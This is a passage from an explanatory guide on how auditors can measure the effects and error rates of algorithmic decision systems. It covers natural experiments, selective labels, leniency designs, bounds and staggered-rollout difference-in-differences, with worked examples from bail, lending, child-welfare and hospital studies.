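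If the errors had been random, these comparisons would show how a wrong score changes decisions. The same researchers tested whether they were random in a longer paper, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Their models predicted the size of the error from the facts of the case substantially better than guessing would, so the glitch affected some kinds of cases more than others.

The main result also suggests that reports whose displayed score was too low were probably more serious in ways the correct score missed. Among reports with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low, and a lower number is unlikely to have made staff more worried. When staff investigated these reports, the county was also more likely to offer the family services or reopen an old case.

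The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that staff didn't follow the displayed score blindly. They had heard the call, and they could look up the correct records in the county's database. They might do worse with a model that produces bad scores from accurate records, because checking the records would reveal nothing wrong. The evidence on false flags is thin because only 41 reports in the longer analysis had one. Fogliato and colleagues found signs that these flags led to unnecessary investigations, but the estimates did not meet their threshold for statistical significance.

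None of this measures the tool's benefit, because every report in the comparison had a score, right or wrong, and the benefit depends on what staff would have done without one. Staff who ignored the software completely would also have overridden its mistakes. Allegheny's staff do seem to have paid attention to it. After the launch, they investigated 77% of the reports that should have had a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the others, down from 61%. But that evidence comes from comparing the periods before and after the launch, not from the glitch.

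### New versions of a model

When an organization replaces its model, people's scores change. *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) uses successive versions of a model as an instrument to find out which of an applicant's characteristics affect later success. In its example, a university predicts college grades from SAT scores and high school grades, and applicants know how much weight each one gets. When the SAT's weight goes up, applicants prepare harder for it. If the university changes the weights for reasons unrelated to who is applying, the resulting changes in SAT scores don't reflect the family advantages that usually go with high scores.

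One regression estimates how applicants' characteristics respond to the weights, and another estimates how their later college grades respond. Combining the two gives the effect of each characteristic on grades, much as dividing one difference by another gave the effect of the hidden scores. In a simulation based on records of 1,000 students, the researchers set the true effect of SAT scores on college grades to zero. Ordinary regression estimated that 100 extra SAT points raised grades by about 0.05 points. The two-stage estimate approached zero over 5,000 rounds of one applicant each.

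The method assumes that relationships are linear and that applicants fully know the weights and respond to them rationally. It also requires college grades for every applicant, but a real university has grades only for the students it admits. It estimates the effects of applicants' characteristics, so an auditor can't use it to determine whether the admissions system does any good.

An auditor could use a version change as an instrument for who gets an alert. The auditor can run both versions on the stored inputs to find the patients whom only the new version would flag, then compare the outcomes of those seen before the switch with those seen after. Patients whom both versions treat alike would show whether outcomes were changing anyway. The auditor would know exactly whose alerts had changed, which is unusual for an instrument. However, a hospital may retrain a model because its patients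 have changed, and then the timing of the switch is related to the kinds of patients it sees. An update that a vendor sends to every customer on a fixed schedule is a more credible instrument, provided the hospital doesn't retrain its staff in the same week.

### Outages and bans

An outage at an AI provider cuts off many customers at once. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 technology providers from January 2025 to October 2026. Wu used it to study people who run automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both the release of new programs and the trades of existing ones.

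On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of operators releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level (95% interval 49% to 92%). Over four days, the total fell by about 15%, with an interval that barely excludes zero. Existing programs made arbitrage trades, which profit from price differences between exchanges, at 99% of their normal rate (96% to 102%). Releases did not change consistently in the hours before an outage, and the number of operators releasing contracts of any kind, most of them unrelated to trading, barely changed.

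Whether the outages were unrelated to the work they interrupted depends on what caused them. Of the disruptions at AI model developers that had a stated cause, 19% came from overload, which is more likely when demand is high, and programmers may be unusually busy then. Another 27% came from failures at cloud companies, which could take down other tools that programmers need and so violate exclusion. Adjusting for cloud outages left the estimate almost unchanged, at 66%. But 95% of status reports gave no cause, so an auditor can't simply keep the outages that look most like accidents.

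Wu found that liquidations, in which existing programs repay part of a borrower's debt in exchange for discounted collateral, fell to about a quarter of their usual rate during outages in the main sample (11% to 61%). This is a warning sign because these programs act in milliseconds and shouldn't depend on a chatbot. Wu doesn't explain the fall, but lists unrecorded infrastructure failures and the irregular timing of liquidations among the possible reasons. Either would mean that some outages coincided with something else that affected trading.

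The study estimates the effect of outages, not the effect of using AI. To get the second from the first, Wu would have to divide by the change in AI use, but can't see which operators use which service or whether they switch to a competitor during an outage. An outage is also a poor substitute for never having had the tool. Operators may release a delayed program a few days later. Wu also cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when the assistant went down. An auditor who looked only at those outages might conclude that the assistant had no effect, even though the agents had learned from it.

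A sudden ban on an AI service would give people more time to adapt, so it could better show how they would work without the service. But a regulator may impose a ban because the service has already done harm, and some users will find ways around the ban. A national ban also starts everywhere in the country on the same day, so the auditor would need a similar country without a ban to estimate what would have happened anyway.

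## Judging a system's errors when refused cases have no outcome

Cutoffs, assignment rules and accidents help an auditor measure what a system changed. An auditor may also want to know how often a system's predictions are wrong, and whether they are wrong more often for one group than another. This requires comparing predictions with outcomes, but refused borrowers and detained defendants have no outcome to compare, which is known as the selective labels problem.

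According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized the problem for machine learning in 2017, but medical researchers had long studied a closely related one called verification bias. It arises because doctors confirm a disease only in the patients they choose to test.

### How the records mislead

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and an officer approves 600 of them. An auditor wants to test software that flags likely defaulters.

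| | Approved (outcome known) | Refused (outcome unknown) | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would default | 36 | 84 | 120 |
| Would default, and the software flags them | 18 (50%) | 75 (89%) | 93 (78%) |
| Would repay | 564 | 316 | 880 |
| Would repay, but the software flags them | 82 (15%) | 225 (71%) | 307 (35%) |

The bank's records contain only the first column of numbers. Judging by that column, the software catches half of all defaulters and rarely flags anyone who would repay. In fact, it catches 78% of defaulters and wrongly flags 35% of the people who would repay. These figures differ because the officer had already refused most of the applicants who looked risky, so the records contain few of the people the software tends to flag.

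The outcomes of approved applicants with similar files can't reliably stand in for the missing outcomes of refused applicants, because the officer may have acted on something unrecorded, such as an evasive answer.

Comparisons between groups can go wrong in the same way. If judges release Black defendants only when they seem very safe, but release white defendants more freely, the two groups of released defendants differ in ways that have nothing to do with the algorithm. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that an assessment based only on observed outcomes may misstate that accuracy, for example by overstating it if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

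### Lenient and strict reviewers

People who decide similar cases often disagree. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) describes a 1932 study of New Jersey judges who received convicted defendants at random. The harshest judge imprisoned 57.7% of them and the most lenient 33.6%. Such differences are unfair to defendants, but they help an auditor. When reviewers receive cases at random, the lenient and strict ones get comparable people, and the auditor can see outcomes for some people whom the strict reviewers would have refused.

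Suppose three loan officers receive comparable applicants:

| Share of applicants approved | Default rate among those approved | Approved and defaulted, as a share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6% | 3.6% |
| 80% | 9% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 10.5% | 9.45% |
| 100% (extrapolated) | 12% | 12% |

The default rate rises by 1.5 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the approval rate. An officer who approved everyone would see the default rate of the whole applicant pool. Extending a straight line through the three officers' results puts that rate at 12%. The auditor can extrapolate the software's errors in the same way, by counting the approved applicants who defaulted after the software had flagged them.

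This works only if an officer affects repayment solely by approving or refusing the loan. An officer who also sets the interest rate could cause some of the defaults.

The auditor also has to assume that the line stays straight all the way to an approval rate of 100%. No officer in the example approves the last tenth of applicants, and the line implies that 25.5% of them would default. That is plausible, since the extra approvals between the first two officers default at a rate of 18%, and those between the second and third at 22.5%. If 40% of the last tenth would default, the overall rate would be 13.45% instead of 12%. The line is wrong at low approval rates, since it gives an officer who approves 10% of applicants a negative default rate. But the auditor only needs it to be accurate near 100%, so one very lenient officer is more useful than several strict ones.

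The officers don't have to agree about which applicants are risky, because at 100% approval nobody is refused and skill makes no difference. But if the lenient officers are also better at spotting bad risks, they will have fewer defaults, which will pull down the high-approval end of the line and make the extrapolated rate too low.

### Bail recommendations in New York City

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) applies this method to 595,186 New York bail cases from November 2008 to November 2013, involving 367,434 white or Black defendants and 268 judges. New York assigns judges to shifts by rotation, so defendants arrested at the same time and place get a judge more or less by chance. Judges released 73% of the defendants.

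The researchers trained a machine-learning model on the released defendants to predict misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. The model's inputs excluded race, ethnicity and gender. The researchers had it recommend release for the 73% of defendants with the lowest predicted risk. Judges never saw these recommendations, so the study measures disparity in the algorithm's recommendations, not the effect of showing them to judges.

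A gap in release recommendations could reflect a difference in how defendants would behave. To remove that part, the researchers compared white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Let Y* be 1 if a defendant would commit misconduct if released, and let T be 1 if the algorithm recommends release. For each race r, the two rates they needed are

$$P(T=1\mid Y^*=1,r)=\frac{\rho_r}{\mu_r}\qquad P(T=1\mid Y^*=0,r)=\frac{E[T\mid r]-\rho_r}{1-\mu_r}$$

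where μ is the share of defendants who would commit misconduct and ρ is the share who would commit misconduct and for whom the algorithm recommends release. Everyone has a recommendation, so the missing outcomes affect only μ and ρ. The researchers calculated both for each judge's released defendants, adjusted them for court and time, and extrapolated to a judge who releases everyone.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
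|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Recommended for release, among those who would | 65% | 49% |
| Recommended for release, among those who would not | about 85% | about 83% |

The last two rows follow from the published estimates. Averaging the two gaps, weighted by how common each kind of defendant is, gives an unwarranted disparity of 7.9 percentage points (95% interval 6.5 to 9.3). The raw gap in recommendations was 10.4 points. Unwarranted disparity explains 77% of the raw gap according to the abstract, or 76% using the rounded figures in the text. The rest reflects the higher estimated rate of misconduct among Black defendants.

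Most of the disparity comes from defendants who would commit misconduct if released. Within this group, the algorithm recommended release much more often for white defendants than for Black defendants. A common fairness test compares only defendants who would not commit misconduct, and at New York's release rate it would have found no statistically significant gap. Two auditors studying the same algorithm with the same data can therefore reach opposite conclusions if each reports only one fairness measure and they choose different ones.

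Correcting for the missing outcomes made little difference to the estimated disparity in New York, where judges released nearly three-quarters of defendants. The estimate from released defendants alone was 1.2 points lower than the corrected one, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The choice of extrapolation also mattered little, since a straight line gave 8.6 points and a quadratic curve gave 8.0. However, these results don't show that the correction is unnecessary for a lender that refuses most applicants.

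A harder problem is that "misconduct" includes rearrest, which depends on where the police look. If they watch Black neighborhoods more closely, some Black defendants will be recorded as committing misconduct for behavior that would go unnoticed elsewhere. Extrapolation can't correct for this, because the outcome itself is then a biased measure of behavior.

### Building an algorithm from the same records

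A study that finds a disparity doesn't say how to remove it. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, trace the disparity to the model's inputs. They work with linear models, which compute a risk score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. For such a model, the racial gap in scores among defendants with the same misconduct potential is

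$$\Delta=\sum_k \Gamma_k\beta_k$$

Here β is an input's weight and Γ is the racial difference in that input among defendants with the same misconduct potential. Suppose Black defendants are 10 percentage points more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential, perhaps because of past policing. If the model adds 5 points of risk for a conviction, this input alone raises Black defendants' scores by half a point on average. To correct this, the researchers subtract Γ from the input for every Black defendant before fitting the model. Since Γ depends on outcomes that nobody observed for detained defendants, they again estimated it by extrapolating across judges.

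A conventional model with 12 inputs gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than white defendants with the same potential. The adjusted model has no such gap by construction, and its mean squared error was 12.1% lower. The accuracy gain came from correcting for the missing outcomes, which on its own cut the error by about 12.5% and left the racial gap almost unchanged. Removing the gap then raised the error slightly. The researchers describe the combined result as a rare case of gaining fairness without losing accuracy, but an agency that had already corrected its model for missing outcomes would lose a little accuracy by removing the gap. That loss is still worth accepting for the gain in fairness. The accuracy figures depend on the same extrapolation as the adjustment, so they aren't an independent check on it.

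The researchers also built versions of the adjusted model using only data on released defendants, without correcting for selection. The remaining disparity was small and not statistically significant, so a jurisdiction without rotating judges might still be able to use the fairness adjustment.

Because the adjustment uses race explicitly, an agency in the United States that applies it could face a claim of disparate treatment, but leaving the gap in place could expose the agency to a claim of disparate impact. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the work in June 2025 as *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*.

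### Objections to leniency designs

Researchers can also use random assignment to reviewers to estimate how a decision affects people. If defendants randomly assigned to strict judges later earn less, detention may be the cause. This method uses the reviewer's leniency as an instrument and estimates the effect for people whose treatment depends on which reviewer they get. Chyn and colleagues count at least 136 studies that use it. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) responds to the main objections and illustrates its advice with 32,514 first-time patent applications from US startups.

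Critics often doubt that assignment is random. Some judges may sit at certain times of day or specialize in certain kinds of cases, much as the child protection teams chose their sessions. The guide therefore recommends learning how the office assigns cases and comparing only reviewers who could have received the same case, such as patent examiners in the same technical unit in the same year. As in a cutoff study, the auditor then checks balance on facts fixed before assignment, such as earlier venture funding. In the patent data, seven of eight such checks found no difference significant at the 5% level, and the eighth found one significant at 5% but not at 1%. New York's judge rotation also passed a balance check. These checks cover only recorded facts, so the argument that assignment is random still depends mainly on knowing the office's procedures.

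Reviewers may also affect applicants in ways other than approving or refusing them. A strict patent examiner might also be slow, and delay could hurt a startup whether or not it gets the patent. The guide suggests testing for this by using review speed as the outcome.

Another objection is that reviewers rank cases differently. In a model that Chyn and colleagues describe, a judge detains anyone whose estimated risk is above a personal threshold,

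$$\tau=\frac{b}{a+b+c}$$

where a is the cost the judge attaches to releasing someone who then commits misconduct, b is the cost of detaining someone who wouldn't have, and c is the benefit of detaining someone who would have. If judges differ only in these values, a lenient judge releases everyone a strict judge would release, plus some others. Monotonicity then holds, but it fails if judges also differ in what they know or how well they read people. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a 2022 study of radiologists in which skill accounted for about 40% of the variation in leniency. Giving an AI tool to only some reviewers could create similar differences.

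As with risk scores that push decisions both ways, the estimate can then mislead and even have the wrong sign. Suppose 20% of all applicants would get a loan only from a lenient officer, and 10% only from a strict one. A loan raises yearly income by $100 for the first group and by $300 for the second. Average income is then $10 lower under the lenient officer (20% of $100 minus 10% of $300), who approves 10 percentage points more applicants. Dividing the difference in income by the difference in approval rates gives an estimated effect of −$100 per loan, even though loans raise income in both groups.

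Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues reply that a weaker condition, average monotonicity, is enough. For each case, the reviewers who would approve it must be more lenient on average than those who would refuse it. With many reviewers, this allows a good deal of disagreement. An auditor can test the condition's consequences by looking at cases where the decision depends on the reviewer's leniency. The same regression can estimate what share of these cases have some trait, such as venture funding, and a share below zero or above 100% would mean something is wrong. The patent data passed this test, but nobody yet knows how often it would catch a real failure.

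Better evidence comes from courts where several judges rule on the same case. A 2025 study by Sigstad, which the guide cites, found that judges often violate strict monotonicity, but not by enough to cause substantial bias. This is fairly convincing for judges, but would be less so for a hospital where some doctors follow an AI system closely and others ignore it. The extrapolations for New York avoid the problem because they don't require monotonicity.

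The last objection is statistical. An auditor doesn't know each reviewer's true leniency and has to estimate it from that reviewer's cases. If a reviewer has decided 20 cases, each case makes up 5% of the estimate. The reasons for approving a strong application therefore leak into the instrument, and the result moves toward the plain comparison of approved and refused applicants, which is biased. The fraction of the original bias that remains in ordinary two-stage least squares is approximately

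$$\frac{1}{(1-R^2)\,E[F]}$$

where F measures how strongly the reviewers' identities predict decisions, and R² is the share of variation in decisions that they explain, which is usually close to zero. An F of 5 leaves about a fifth of the bias. Economists call this the problem of many weak instruments.

The guide recommends an estimator called UJIVE, which leaves each case out when calculating the leniency of that case's reviewer. If an office assigns a shift's cases to one reviewer, the auditor may have to leave out the whole shift. In the patent data, UJIVE estimates still showed that a first patent led startups to file and win more patents, but the standard errors were three to four times as large as those from ordinary two-stage least squares with every examiner as an instrument. The smaller errors overstated the precision of the results, so an auditor should be wary of a leniency study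 that has hundreds of reviewers and narrow intervals but doesn't use UJIVE or a similar correction.

Random error in the reviewers' approval rates also weakens extrapolation to full approval, because it flattens the fitted line. New York's judges averaged about 2,200 cases each, which keeps that error small. With 50 cases per reviewer, the estimate for someone whose true approval rate is 73% would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and differences between reviewers could be mostly noise.

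### Worst-case bounds

Many systems have no rotating reviewers. Software may decide every case, or a hospital may send its sickest patients to its most experienced doctor. The auditor can still calculate the lowest and highest values that the missing outcomes allow.

Take the officer who approves 90% of applicants and sees 10.5% of them default. Those defaulters make up 9.45% of all applicants. If every refused applicant would have repaid, the overall default rate is 9.45%. If every one of them would have defaulted, it is 19.45%. In general, with approval share p and default rate d among the approved,

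$$pd\;\le\;\text{overall default rate}\;\le\;pd+(1-p)$$

The range is as wide as the share of people refused. For the officer who approves 60%, it runs from 3.6% to 43.6%. More applicants would not narrow either range, because the outcomes of those refused would still be missing.

An auditor who trusts the random assignment but not the straight line can calculate a range for each officer and keep the values that all the ranges share. In this example, that leaves 9.45% to 19.45%, the most lenient officer's range, which lies inside the other two.

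### Limiting the hidden differences

The worst case is often absurd. Few people would believe that every refused applicant would default when only 10.5% of approved ones do. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, let the auditor limit how different the refused applicants can be. If approved applicants with recorded facts x default at a rate μ₁(x), the auditor assumes that refused applicants with the same recorded facts satisfy

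$$\underline{\Gamma}\,\mu_1(x)\;\le\;P(\text{default}\mid\text{refused},x)\;\le\;\overline{\Gamma}\,\mu_1(x)$$

Setting both limits to 1 means that hidden factors make no difference. Suppose instead that refused applicants are one to two times as likely to default as approved ones. If we ignore recorded facts for simplicity, the refused tenth of applicants defaults at a rate between 10.5% and 21%, and the overall default rate is between 10.5% and 11.55%.

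That range is much narrower, but it excludes the 12% found by comparing the three officers. A figure of 12% would require refused applicants to be about 2.4 times as likely to default as approved ones. An upper limit of 3 gives a range of 10.5% to 12.6%, which includes 12%. The auditor can't determine from one officer's data whether to choose 2 or 3, so a narrow range may only reflect a strong assumption.

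Rambachan and colleagues used 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia from July 2017 to July 2019. About a third of these became loans, after the bank approved them and the customer accepted. The researchers trained their own credit score on the funded loans and tested how much its measured performance depended on the upper limit, keeping the lower limit at 1.

| Measure | No hidden differences | With a higher upper limit |
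|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.637 | 0.575 to 0.705 (limit 1.5) |
| Mean squared error | 0.143 | 0.138 to 0.182 (limit 2) |

An AUC of 0.575 is not much better than guessing, so even a moderate hidden difference leaves it unclear whether this score is useful.

The comparison between income groups held up better. Assuming no hidden differences, the score's mean squared error was 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for those above the median. The ranges for the two groups don't overlap until the upper limit reaches 1.69, so the disparity could be an illusion only if unfunded applicants can be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same recorded facts. Reporting the result this way is helpful because people who know the business can debate whether that specific number is plausible.

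The lower limit of 1 needs as much scrutiny, because it assumes that unfunded applicants are no safer than the bank's own borrowers. Some of these applicants turned the bank down, perhaps after getting a better offer from a competitor, and they could be safer. Allowing for them might reduce the published breakdown value of 1.69.

Other information can narrow the range. A bank might know whether a refused applicant defaulted on a credit card, and Rambachan and colleagues show how to use such a substitute if it is as informative about refused applicants as about approved ones. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed outcome. For the uncertain cases, it uses experts' guesses about what would have happened. Their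 guesses may be the best information available, but experts trained like the treating doctors could make the same mistakes.

### When a wide range settles the question

An auditor often doesn't need an exact error rate. If a regulator asks only whether fewer than 20% of all applicants would default, a range of 9.45% to 19.45% is enough to conclude that they would. If the limit is 15%, the range is inconclusive because the true rate could be above or below it.

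Comparing two policies can be easier than measuring either one. In *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) note that cases both policies refuse don't affect which is better. Suppose a bank officer approves 1,800 of 2,000 applicants, and 189 of those approved default. The bank considers replacing the officer with a model that would refuse 100 of the people the officer approved, of whom 80 defaulted and 20 repaid. The model would approve 40 of the 200 people the officer refused.

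A decision is correct if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. Taken separately, the officer is correct in 80.6% to 90.6% of cases and the model in 83.6% to 93.6%. Subtracting one range from the other suggests that the model could be anywhere from 7 percentage points worse to 13 points better.

But 160 of the missing outcomes belong to people whom both the officer and the model would refuse. These don't affect the comparison, because the two decisions are either both right or both wrong. Among the 100 people whom only the model refuses, it makes 60 more correct decisions than the officer. The 40 people whom only the model approves could raise or lower that difference by at most 40. The model therefore makes between 20 and 100 more correct decisions, an improvement of 1 to 5 percentage points, whatever the missing outcomes are. This treats both kinds of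 mistake as equally bad. If refusing someone who would have repaid were five times as bad as granting a loan that defaults, the same data would not show which is better.

Guerdan and colleagues applied the idea to about 48,000 records from a program for high-risk patients. They asked whether an algorithm alone would do better than doctors who used its scores along with their own judgment, and measured how often each policy was right to leave a patient out. The data didn't identify individual doctors, so the researchers couldn't compare lenient with strict ones. Instead, they assumed a limit on how far unrecorded facts could have shifted a patient's odds of enrollment.

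The algorithm alone did worse in every patient group the researchers examined except white patients under 65, for whom the range for the difference between the two policies included zero. Separate ranges for each policy showed the algorithm doing worse only for patients aged 65 and over. The researchers used synthetic records that preserved the original data's averages and correlations but not individual patients, and they don't present the result as a judgment of the program. The result does show that the method can make an inconclusive comparison conclusive.

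Auditors may also ask whether a fairer rule exists. Under US employment law, a procedure that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer equally well with less harm. Liu, Molinari and Velez provide a test of a deployed rule that assumes nothing about why outcomes are missing. They count errors in each group and measure fairness by how equally the groups receive the favorable decision. If the data show that the rule can't be among the best available, the method constructs a single alternative that makes fewer errors in both groups and is no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

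This is possible because known outcomes can outweigh missing ones. Suppose a rule predicts default for one type of applicant, but 70% of applicants of that type got loans anyway and repaid them. The rule is wrong about most of these applicants even if the other 30% would all have defaulted. Changing its prediction for this type reduces errors, and the method looks for a set of such changes that doesn't widen the gap between groups. If it finds none, the auditor still can't call the rule efficient, because too many outcomes may be missing to tell. The October 2026 draft presents the theory, and its applications to real data are still in preparation.

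## How comparisons across a staggered rollout work

An auditor who has no cutoff, software fault or rotating reviewers to use can often use the timing of a rollout, because organizations rarely switch on a new system everywhere at once. A hospital group may install an alert at three hospitals this spring and at the rest next year. Until then, the auditor can use the remaining hospitals to see how event rates change without the alert. Difference-in-differences takes the change at sites that adopted the system and subtracts the change at sites that did not.

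### Two groups and two periods

Suppose a hospital's event rate falls from 10% to 9% after it introduces an alert, while the rate at a second hospital, which has no alert, falls from 5% to 4.5%. The estimated effect is −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5 percentage points. In general, if D is 1 for sites that adopt between periods 1 and 2 and 0 for the others, the estimate is

$$\tau=E[Y_2-Y_1\mid D=1]-E[Y_2-Y_1\mid D=0]$$

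Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, show that this equals the average effect on the sites that adopted if two main assumptions hold. The central one is parallel trends, which says that without the system the average outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups:

$$E[Y_2(0)-Y_1(0)\mid D=1]=E[Y_2(0)-Y_1(0)\mid D=0]$$

The groups can start at different levels. If the first hospital has always had sicker patients, the resulting selection bias is the same in both periods and cancels out.

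The other assumption is no anticipation, meaning that the system has no effect before it starts. If nurses train for the alert a month early and begin watching patients more closely, the "before" figure already includes part of the effect. *Difference-in-Differences for Health Policy and Practice* (Feng, Ganguli and colleagues, 2025) also lists no spillover as a requirement, which fails if doctors who work at both hospitals carry new habits from one to the other.

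Parallel trends can hold in percentage points but fail in proportions, or the reverse. Each hospital's event rate fell by a tenth of its starting value. If the two rates would have fallen by the same proportion without the alert, the alert had no effect, and the half-point benefit appears only because the changes were compared in percentage points. The choice of scale matters less when the two groups start at similar levels.

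### Many sites and many dates

For a rollout with many start dates, the standard tool is a regression with site and period effects, which economists call two-way fixed effects:

$$Y_{it}=\alpha_i+\lambda_t+\beta D_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

Here α accounts for permanent differences between sites, λ accounts for changes common to all sites, and D is 1 once site i has the system. With two groups and two periods, β equals the difference-in-differences above.

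An event study replaces D with a separate indicator for each period before and after adoption, leaving out the last period before adoption as the reference. Researchers plot the coefficients against time since adoption. Those before adoption should be near zero if the groups' outcomes were following parallel trends and nobody reacted early, while later ones show how the effect changes over time.

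### How the standard regression goes wrong

Suppose two sites adopt a tool that helps staff catch urgent cases. The outcome is the number of extra cases caught per week, which would have stayed at zero without the tool.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A (adopts in period 2) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Site B (adopts in period 3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The tool's effects are 1 and then 3 at site A, and 1 at site B, so the average effect is 1.67, but the regression estimates an average effect of exactly 0.

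The regression averages two comparisons. Between periods 1 and 2, A adopts and B does not, which gives (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = +1, the correct effect. Between periods 2 and 3, B adopts, and the regression uses A as the control, which gives (1 − 0) − (3 − 1) = −1. A's outcome rose by 2 because the tool was becoming more useful there, but the regression subtracts that rise as if B's outcome would have risen by the same amount without the tool. If A's effect had stayed at 1, the second comparison would also have been +1 and the regression would have been right.

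Written in terms of the true effects, the estimate is

$$\beta=1\times\tau_{A2}-\tfrac12\,\tau_{A3}+\tfrac12\,\tau_{B3}=1-1.5+0.5=0$$

Site A's effect in period 3 has a negative weight, so the more the tool helps A in that period, the worse the tool looks. The weights depend on the part of the treatment indicator D that the site and period effects don't predict. Because A has the tool in most periods and both sites have it in period 3, those effects predict a D of 7/6 for A in period 3. The actual value is 1, which leaves a remainder of −1/6 and makes the weight negative.

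The effects of AI tools are likely to grow as staff learn when to trust a tool and how to fit it into their work, and as vendors release better versions. Suppose an update in period 3 raises the effect to 3 at both sites, so that B's outcomes are 0, 0 and 3. The second comparison is then (3 − 0) − (3 − 1) = +1, and the regression also gives 1, the effect of the old version. Kennedy-Shaffer (2024), in *A Generalized Difference-in-Differences Estimator*, derives the general result that if effects depend only on the calendar date, comparing a new adopter with an earlier one gives the effect as it was before the new site adopted.

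Effects can also shrink, for example when staff tire of false alarms. If the effect is 3 in a site's first period with the system and 1 in its second, A's outcomes are 0, 3 and 1 and B's are 0, 0 and 3. The regression returns 4, larger than any true effect.

An event study estimated with the same kind of regression doesn't solve the problem, because effects from one period after adoption can contaminate the coefficient for another, as Hull (2026) notes in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*

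### Comparisons that use only untreated sites

A decomposition that Andrew Goodman-Bacon published in 2021 splits the regression estimate into its two-group comparisons and gives the weight on each. In the example, half the weight falls on the comparison that uses A as a control after A has adopted. An auditor can use the decomposition to see how much the estimate relies on such comparisons, but it doesn't remove them from the estimate.

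Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna's method avoids them. It estimates a separate group-time effect for each group of sites that adopted in period g, in each later period t:

$$ATT(g,t)=E[Y_t-Y_{g-1}\mid G=g]-E[Y_t-Y_{g-1}\mid G>t]$$

G is the period in which a site adopts, so the second term includes only sites that still don't have the system in period t. The auditor then averages these effects using weights that are never negative, such as the number of treated observations used to estimate each effect.

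The imputation method developed by Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess uses more of the untreated data. The auditor fits site and period effects using only observations from before adoption and from sites that never adopt, then uses them to predict what each treated site's outcome would have been without the system. The actual outcome minus this prediction estimates the effect for that site and period, and the auditor averages these estimates.

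Both methods need a control group. In the example, both sites have the tool by period 3, so the methods can recover only A's effect of 1 in period 2. If there were also a site C that never adopted the tool and whose outcome stayed at 0, both methods would recover all three effects and their average of 1.67. The standard regression's estimate would also improve, but only to 1, because the regression gives A's period-3 effect a weight of zero. Once an organization has installed a system everywhere, no estimator can recover much about its effect from new data.

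### How often the choice of estimator matters

In a November 2026 working paper, Hull tested how much this problem has affected published research, using AI agents to search ten economics journals and rerun 1,430 staggered-adoption analyses from 116 papers. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio, 2026) applied the same protocol to 355 analyses from 40 business papers. The table compares the newer methods with the standard regression, leaving out analyses that depend on very few sites or other clusters.

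| | Economics, group-time | Economics, imputation | Business, group-time | Business, imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with standard estimates | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Estimates that change sign | 14.9% | 12.0% | 25.1% | 18.0% |
| Change sign and differ significantly | about 4% | about 3% | 10.2% | 7.2% |
| Average increase in standard error | 40% | 9% | 61% | 30% |

Many of the sign changes in economics are noise around small effects. After allowing for noise, Hull estimates that the standard regression gives a statistically significant result with the wrong sign in 2.4% of cases when judged against group-time effects, or 0.7% when judged against imputation. Negative weights are usually small. In the median economics analysis, about 8% of treated observations have negative weights, and they carry only 1.4% of the total absolute weight. In the two-site example, one of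 the three treated observations has a negative weight, and it carries 25% of the total. But de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's *Two-Way Fixed Effects Estimators with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, which introduced the concern, found that half the weights were negative in two published articles.

These results are reassuring for economics as a whole, but less so for AI rollouts. In economics, sign changes were more common when more sites had the treatment from the start and less common when more sites never got it. In the business papers, which often study platforms and product features, estimates differed most when firms entered or left the data and when every site eventually adopted. In business data without entry and exit, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.99. The business comparison covers only about 30 papers, so one paper can shift the figures a lot. Still, an AI tool that every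 branch gets within a year has the features that caused these problems. The auditor can calculate the negative weights from the adoption dates alone, before looking at outcomes.

Neither study tests the parallel trends assumption. The standard regression and its replacements all rely on some version of it, so their estimates can be similar and still all be wrong.

### Why flat earlier trends are weak evidence

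Researchers usually defend the parallel trends assumption by showing that the groups' outcomes moved together before the launch. A clear divergence is a good reason to doubt the design, but the lack of a statistically significant one is only weak evidence that the assumption holds.

Suppose that before the launch, the event rate at adopting hospitals was falling by 0.2 points a month relative to the others, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.1. The usual test would find no significant trend. But if the trend were real and continued for five months after the launch, it would look like a 1-point benefit from the alert. Tests like this often have little power because rollouts involve few sites. Feng and colleagues point out that when whole sites adopt together, analyzing individual patients is unlikely to add much power.

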